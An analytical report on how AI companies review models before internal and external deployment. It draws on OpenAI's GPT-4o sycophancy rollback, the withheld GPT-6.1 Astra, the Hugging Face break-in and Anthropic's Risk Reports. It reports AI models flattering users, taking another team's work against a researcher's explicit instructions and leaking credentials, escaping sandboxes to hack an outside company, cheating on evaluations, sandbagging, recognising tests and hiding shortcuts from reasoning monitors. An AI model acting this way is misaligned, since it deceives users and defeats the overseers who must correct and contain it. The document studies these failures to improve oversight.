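In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. It agreed too readily, encouraged people's anger and doubts, and could urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's post-mortem that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gives an unusually frank account of the release review.

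OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training that each looked helpful. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like agreement, and OpenAI came to think this reward had weakened another one that had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations and a trial with a small share of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. Experts also tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery.

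OpenAI therefore chose favourable numbers over a few people's unease, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account, so readers do not learn who heard the testers' doubts or who set them aside. The framework's SAG review would probably not have caught the problem either, because the threshold for severe harm is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a flattering chatbot has no obvious way of causing harm near that scale. But a product that hundreds of millions of people use can do a lot of damage while staying far below that threshold.

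Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. This changed the rule for deciding as well as the tests, which seems right, because a new flattery test wouldn't catch other behaviour problems.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

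In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice but announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its Astra model. It had already determined that the first Astra needed tougher safeguards because of its hacking ability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that those safeguards included training the model to resist harmful requests and monitoring its activity. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, warned that they might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

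Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the company held off on releasing a new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its task and its authorization, or on how it told users about the work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A coding agent would fall short in these ways if it edited files nobody asked it to touch or claimed to have run tests it never ran.

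GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models in that it was less lazy, according to Jain, meaning that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within bounds. An agent that keeps looking for a way around every obstacle will sometimes get around one that was put there on purpose. OpenAI gave more weight to measured improvement than to doubts about behaviour in the GPT-4o case. It did the opposite here, although it does not appear to have linked the decision to the promise it made in 2025.

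Much less is known about who decided. Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the SAG recommended holding the model back, whether anyone in leadership wanted to release it, what result would have been good enough, or whether the company set that standard before seeing the results.

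It is not clear which process applied. Staying within scope could fall under the framework, because OpenAI lists a model's reliable obedience to instructions as one possible argument that it is safe, and counts lying to users as evidence against that. The decision could equally have come from the separate rule on behaviour. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which leaves open whether the SAG sees every one of them.

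The timing also makes it hard to generalise from this case. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and CBS News notes that its executives and those of other AI companies were about to meet President Trump. The decision shows that OpenAI can hold back a flagship model for reasons other than a weapons risk, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it were under less scrutiny and a rival were about to launch.

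### Should reviewers have a veto?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the experts who draft Anthropic's Risk Reports can only try to persuade the executives who decide whether to release a model. A binding veto would let these reviewers block a release for as long as they objected.

The main argument for a veto is that advice is easiest to ignore when it is most inconvenient. At Larkfield, the advice to wait five weeks has to be weighed against revenue and a promised date, but a veto would let the reviewers delay the launch despite both. A veto might also get them the evidence sooner, because a product lead who knows that the reviewers can stop the launch has a reason to bring it to them in March. Critics of OpenAI doubt that its leaders weigh safety properly when left to themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging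 a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet.

The arguments against a veto are also serious. People will blame a reviewer for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful medicine by a year, so someone with a veto and no responsibility for the benefits will tend to refuse too often. Executives can weigh both sides, and they are clearly accountable if they get it wrong. Anthropic raises a further problem in explaining why it will not bind itself to every safeguard it recommends for the industry. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument has some force, but any company in a race can make it at any time, so someone who does not gain from the race needs to check it.

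A veto could also make reviewers weaker. If OpenAI's leadership, which chooses the SAG's members every year, had to obey the group, it would have a stronger reason to appoint agreeable people. Reviewers might also hesitate to raise a moderate concern if that would stop the whole launch.

The two OpenAI cases do not settle whether reviewers should have a veto, because neither is a known example of executives overruling a clear recommendation to stop, which is the situation a veto is for. With GPT-4o, a veto for the SAG would probably have made no difference, since the problem was outside its remit. A veto for the testers might not have helped either, because people who feel that a model is slightly off may not be willing to stop a launch over it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though no reviewer had a formal veto.

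A temporary hold seems better than either a purely advisory role or an absolute veto. Larkfield could let its chief risk officer stop a release until the board's risk committee has heard both sides. The product lead would then have to ask for the meeting, whereas under a purely advisory system the risk officer has to try to reach the directors while the launch goes ahead. The hold would delay the release by a few days if the committee can meet quickly, and the directors would have to learn enough to judge the dispute.

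A hold matters most when a company cannot undo a release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on its own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

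## Review before a model is used inside the company

Frontier developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, so a hold at release comes after staff have already been using the model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Larkfield's engineers will have had access to their new model for about two months by 14 May, and nobody has reviewed that use.

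Some models never get a release review, because the company has no plan to release them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is more capable than its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is for internal use only and scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

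AI companies may keep more of their models in-house. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic described discussions about keeping future frontier models inside the labs. Anthropic commented that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. If models are reviewed only at release, a model that a company considers too dangerous for customers could get less scrutiny than one it sells.

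### What is different about internal use

Customers usually reach a model through a product with filters and limits. Employees may use it with fewer restrictions and can connect it to systems that customers can't. OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

An accident at OpenAI in May 2026 shows why review before internal use matters. A researcher was working on a mathematical proof with an internal model. When the model got stuck, it proposed taking another team's work, and the researcher told it twice to write the proof itself. The model agreed but tried to take the other team's work anyway, and in the process exposed the researcher's login credential in a public code repository. It could do this because it was working with an employee's access. OpenAI disabled the keys of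 its entire staff as a precaution and took the model out of service for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026).

A model used inside an AI company can also affect the company's judgement of risk. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic considered a model that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Larkfield's engineers have written code with the new model. If some of that code runs the biology trial or the virus filter, the model has helped build the tests used to assess it.

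For some risks, internal use may be more dangerous than external use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks at models that act against their developers' intentions, either in ways the company knows about or only in particular situations. It claims that such models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. For biological weapons, external use is probably more dangerous, since a company with millions of customers is much more likely to have a would-be murderer among them than on its staff. A company therefore needs one review before internal use and another before external release, and the two should cover partly different questions.

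### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI was running the test in a closed environment and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

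The technical report that OpenAI later published shows how many chances the company had to step in:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) getting internet access they were not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
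- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day it had connected its own models to the break-in.

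A release review could not have prevented this, because the prototype was not being released. OpenAI's 2025 framework added little protection. It required safeguards before deployment for a model at the High threshold, but required them during development only for a model at the Critical threshold, regardless of release plans. Since a company learns which threshold a model has reached partly by running tests like this one, OpenAI could run a dangerous test on the prototype before anyone knew whether the stricter rule applied.

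It is disputed whether OpenAI followed the framework. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that the company had left out required protections against misbehaving models after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High risk level for hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the models behind the break-in reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition.

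A review before the first test might not have helped much either. A reviewer would have been told that the environment was isolated and the test was routine, and nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the software flaws that the agents later found. Better opportunities for review came on 27 June and 7 July, when staff had evidence that the agents were getting around their limits. Restarting the tests was in effect a new decision to run the model, with much more reason for concern than before. But the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

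According to the same report, when OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Testers often have to remove such protections to measure what a model can do, so a reviewer should ask what will contain the model during the test.

### OpenAI's three stages

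On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a system that requires a safety review before a model is deployed internally and another before it is deployed externally. Until internal deployment, the model stays in research, where staff train and test it in closed environments.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's behaviour, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training. Once employees start using a model for real work, OpenAI has to loosen containment and relies more on the model's training and on controls built into the surrounding software. The company says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

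This closes much of the gap, but the July test was part of the research stage, before the first of these reviews. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI still does not promise that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) will see the decision at each stage.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring flagged the behaviour within twelve minutes, and a person confirmed the alert three minutes later.

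Stopping the run took much longer. It should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to stop, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert was confirmed. OpenAI then halted all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved.

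The halt shows that OpenAI can stop its most valuable work when it decides to. It had already paused parts of its development for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, its first such pause over safety according to Fortune (2026). But each pause followed an incident that OpenAI could not deny. A reviewer with only a worry and ambiguous test results would have found it much harder to get an 11-day halt. On 20 September, the people on duty could not promptly stop even one run that was visibly misbehaving.

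OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, models do not get permission to continue. This addresses the mechanical failure in September but does less about the confusion, because the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

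### Anthropic's review before internal use

Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally. Its August 2026 Risk Report has a section of about a page on a "pre-internal-deployment review process". The section is in the chapter on models that act against their developers' intentions, which suggests that the review mainly looks for that danger. Deliberate misuse of a new model by an employee needs different checks. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" decisions, so the officer's oversight of internal launches also depends on which ones count as relevant.

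The same chapter has a much longer appendix on what happens once staff are using a model. It covers automated checks of stored records, reviews of code changes, and filters that block some actions. Judging by length, which is a crude measure, Anthropic seems to rely more on catching problems during use than on blocking a model before use.

That approach works only if somebody notices the problems. thezvi objects that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in its tests, and that the company found out only through the same records search that revealed the break-ins at three outside companies. Monitoring can improve after such a failure, but the failure is a good reason to also check models before internal use.

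The Risk Report is also a review after the fact, because it covers models already in use. The August edition describes the position on 15 July, so readers learned about Model 2 up to a month late. That may be soon enough for the public to judge a company's general approach, but it is far too slow to prevent an accident, given that OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet to breaking into Hugging Face in less than a week. Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion on the chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's account of its review but could not observe a review.

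### What review costs

Reviewing internal use directly slows research. When OpenAI tightened its requirements in August, vice-president Amelia Glaese said staff would have to wait until their training runs met the new standard, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The delayed work includes some safety research.

The other difficulty is the number of decisions. A company may release a few major models a year, but its researchers start new computing jobs all the time. If Larkfield's staff start 200 jobs a day and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs about eight full-time reviewers. They would probably approve almost everything without reading it closely.

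The benefit is harder to quantify. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, and OpenAI lost weeks of work on its most advanced models afterwards, which suggests that a few days of review would have been worth the delay if it had prevented the incident. But it might not have, for the reasons above. Better monitoring looks more promising in this case. OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI knew what it was looking for by then, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of incident would be.

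Tests before internal use also miss some bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of staff, under monitoring. The model kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have given up, which the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed the bad behaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is a decent argument for a small trial between the review and general use.

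### Which internal uses need a full review

A company can keep the cost down by grading internal uses and saving full review for the riskiest. Maheshwari and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, and say that reporting can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest one. OpenAI's rule on safety cases makes a similar distinction, since it applies only to research jobs in which the model acts as an agent. Larkfield might use a scheme like this:

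| Internal use | Approval |
|---|---|
| Staff ask an already reviewed model questions, and it has no tools | None beyond the model's original review |
| The model writes code in a closed copy of the system, and an engineer checks every change | The team's manager, using a checklist from the risk team |
| The model works unattended for days, or can reach the internet, customer data or the company's safety tests | The risk team, after a small monitored trial |
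| Staff start using the company's most capable model yet, or test dangerous abilities with safeguards off | The chief risk officer, who can hold the work until the board's risk committee has met |

The grade should depend on what the model could do if its containment failed. OpenAI's July test would belong in the bottom row here, because the models were good at hacking and had few safeguards. It would have looked minor if graded by the number of users or the intended purpose, because it was a routine evaluation of a prototype that few people used.

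Someone outside the research team should set the rules for grading, or researchers in a hurry will tend to describe their work as routine. Uses also change, and an engineer who gives the coding model internet access for one afternoon has moved it up a grade, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision. Larkfield could have its software block such access until the right person approves it.

An alert should also raise the grade automatically. Under that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could still have given their advice on 27 June, but the test would have stopped until someone more senior, who had access to the May reports, agreed to restart it.

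## Why AI risks are hard to measure

Every step described so far, from grading an internal use to signing off a release, needs an estimate of how dangerous the model is. Banks base many of their estimates on records of past losses. AI companies have hardly any such records for the harms that worry them most, so they estimate the risk from tests. Test results can be misleading even when the testers are careful and honest.

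### Five links in a risk estimate

A bank that issues credit cards can estimate its losses on a group of customers by multiplying the share who will stop repaying, the amount they will owe by then, and the fraction of that debt the bank won't recover. It has data on millions of earlier customers, and it learns within a year or two how accurate the estimate was.

Larkfield could try the same arithmetic for the risk that its new model helps someone make a virus. It would multiply the number of people who would try, the chance that they get past the safeguards, the amount by which the model raises their chance of success, and the harm if they succeed. If the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, the model's own tendencies take the place of the attackers. That makes five links in all, and the evidence for them is uneven:

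- What the model can do. In Larkfield's trial, 55% of the volunteers with the model finished the task, against 35% of the others. With only 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 10 points in the other direction to 50 points in this one.
- What the model tends to do. Companies have tests of behaviour and records of use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only show that training taught a model to game the tests.
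- Who would misuse it. A company can see the requests it blocks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, in a reply that thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints. But nobody can count the people who would try if the filters were weaker.
- How well the safeguards hold. Larkfield's testers got through in 4 of 60 attempts, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 16%. At the measured rate, someone who made 20 unrelated attempts would have about a 75% chance of getting through at least once.
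- How bad the outcome is. Past epidemics give a very wide range, and there is no record of epidemics that an AI model helped to cause.

Errors in these links multiply. Each kind of risk uses four of the five links, so if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Random errors partly cancel, which makes a factor of about nine more typical. But the errors may not be random if the same team made all four estimates under the same deadline.

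Banks measure risk much less accurately when they have no long record of similar losses. Société Générale could not have calculated the chance of a rogue trader like Jérôme Kerviel from its history of ordinary trading losses. AI companies have no such record for most of their severe risks.

### Tests that understate or overstate ability

A test result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten will usually fail a test that gives it a single attempt, but an attacker who can run it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success.

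The results of safeguard tests also depend on how long the testers try. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, timed how long its staff took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting past a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute could still bypass every system it tested, but a company that stopped testing after an hour would have recorded the newer model as secure.

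Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online, and others probed the evaluation software for information. A score obtained this way shows that a model can find the answer, but not that it can do the work. When the institute asked about the cheating, the models identified it and called it wrong less than half the time. The more capable models were no more likely to cheat, so a company can't correct for cheating based on a model's capability alone.

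Risks are also hard to measure when tests are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that most of the tests of autonomous work that Anthropic relied on in February 2026 were saturated. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were also saturated by August.

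Companies that run out of hard enough tests tend to report that they cannot rule a danger out. Google did so for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in October 2026. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model without safeguards was approaching thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for evading human oversight. This wording is honest about a weak measurement, but it could describe a model just short of a threshold or one well past it.

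### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is only useful if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The actual rates may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

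Anthropic reports that in some scenarios its models recognised a test and acted differently in it, although recognition alone does not prove a change in behaviour. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's further concern about sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A model might sandbag a test of dangerous abilities because a person told it to, or because a low score would improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score could therefore mean either that the model is weak or that it is capable and deceptive.

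Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares tests with real use for models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI because people usually expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. The models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use.

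A test can rank two models correctly and still give the wrong rate of bad behaviour for both. A correct ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between two versions of a model. A release review usually needs the rate itself, because reviewers have to decide whether the chosen version is safe enough.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose Larkfield runs its model 1,000 times and it never does anything catastrophic. The true rate of catastrophes could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million uses a day would lead to about 3,000 catastrophes a day. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the risk is acceptable.

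A company may need a lot of data to detect rare incidents. The records search that uncovered Anthropic's three break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). That is one break-in for every 47,000 transcripts. If such incidents occur at random, a test of 1,000 similar runs would have about a 2% chance of catching one.

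In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its larger search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search provides much better evidence than the first, but Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models and might share their blind spots.

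### How Anthropic turns evidence into a rating

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rates the danger from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, by way of a structured argument. Anthropic makes eight main claims, which cover most of the links above:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
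3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should do little harm.
5. If misalignment of the known or situation-dependent kinds did start to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to limit it.
6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit one caused by hidden misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour.
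7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic then assesses particular routes to disaster, lists the limitations of its argument and decides on an overall rating. It reaches that rating by judgement rather than by applying a formula to the claims.

That judgement is hardest to check for the third claim. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on two of the arguments, only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

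Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Three lookouts who each miss one ship in five will all miss the same ship only once in 125 times if their mistakes are unrelated, but more often if thick fog affects all three. Some of Anthropic's arguments could likewise fail for the same reason. If models recognise tests more often than researchers believe, then both the tests of these models and the experience with earlier ones are weaker evidence, because much of that experience came from tests.

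Anthropic concedes much of this. It lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, might change suddenly as they get larger, and might be misaligned in certain situations in ways that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The assessment also includes a review by Claude of the whole document. A capable model can probably find gaps in an argument, but if this one were wrong, Claude would be the least trustworthy reviewer.

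### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the corresponding risk "very low". In April, when it assessed its Mythos Preview model, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic accepted that the August evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to have come more from lost confidence than from finding that the models were dangerous. The models had also become more capable, and staff were using them for more of the company's work.

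Anthropic's February and August reports may not be exactly comparable. By August, the company had renamed the "sabotage" category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rebuilt its argument about that risk. It had also changed the thresholds for two other dangers, automated research and new biological or chemical weapons. A company should improve its methods as it learns, but each change makes it harder for readers to tell whether a different result reflects a change in the risk or in how it was measured.

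Two executives could both sign off on a "low" risk when one takes it to mean one chance in a hundred and the other one in ten thousand. Readers also need to know what period the label covers, how many deaths would count as a catastrophe, and whether it describes the risk from one company's models or the amount they add to the risk from all companies' models. The April assessment shows that a risk can rise without its label changing.

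A single number can make a risk estimate look more precise than it is. If a company thinks a risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, reporting "0.4%" would hide that uncertainty. Publishing the range would at least show readers how much the company doesn't know.

### What a saturated test can still show

The August report also covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic rated this risk "low", but rud.is says the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, largely because of the saturated tests.

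Those tests still have some uses. A near-perfect score shows that a model has at least the tested ability, and an unexpected drop could reveal a fault or a model that is underperforming on purpose. But Anthropic could argue from the tests that models were not yet able to do a researcher's job only as long as the models were failing. Once models pass, that argument needs other evidence. Model 2 scored 62.8% on the test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, which left room for higher scores.

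Anthropic also had to estimate how much AI had sped up its own research, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

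### What METR accepted and questioned

METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments four times in 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but in at least three of the reviews it had doubts about the evidence or the method.

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

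In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the February Risk Report's chapter on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that it could not do research on its own in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

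In both cases, some of the reassurance came from watching the model after its release, so whoever approved the release did not have it. If METR was right about the February evidence, the decision turned out well, but the evidence available at the time was too weak to justify it.

Much of METR's criticism in May concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, badly framed questions and too few answer options. When summarising the results, Anthropic also counted one person who never directly answered a question as having said no. If Larkfield asked 15 engineers whether its model could replace a junior researcher, and 14 said no while one skipped the question, it could accurately report that nobody said yes, but not that all 15 said no. One missing answer matters in such a small survey because it might have come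 from the engineer who had got the most out of the model.

AI risks are hard to measure partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR had found in earlier research. In METR's November study of Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

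The two figures measure different things. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the whole company speeds up by much less. The survey may still show a trend, because staff had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each time, the increase between surveys is informative even though the size of each reported gain is unreliable.

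METR's October review covered the August chapter on misalignment. According to thezvi, it questioned Anthropic's method but affirmed that the risk is low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' study and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

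This kind of disagreement is likely when a threshold lies inside the margin of error. If the threshold is a doubling and the estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, careful people can put the same company on either side of it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's study. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), using the company's own method, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. The difference between the two companies may be real or may come from how they measure.

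### How training can damage the instrument

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and companies read it for signs of cheating or deception. This is one of the few ways to learn why a model did something. But companies train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and if the penalties also affect the written reasoning, the model can learn to stop mentioning what it is doing.

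*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when much of it had become hidden.

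Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and its safety report says it avoids training directly against its monitors. Such a policy helps but may not be enough. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalised models for admitting to a kind of cheating in their final answers. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, although nobody had penalised the reasoning. The settings were artificial, but companies routinely penalise bad final answers.

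Models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring them even if companies train carefully. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes increased the first ability, while later reward-based training and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

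Outside testers have seen a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

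Seeing a model's written reasoning does not always help a monitor catch violations. Exame describes a simulated security exercise by the institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's rule-breaking. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. The checker may have accepted a plausible excuse in the reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation, and in other research the reasoning helped, so this single result may not be typical.

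### What a reviewer misses in a summary

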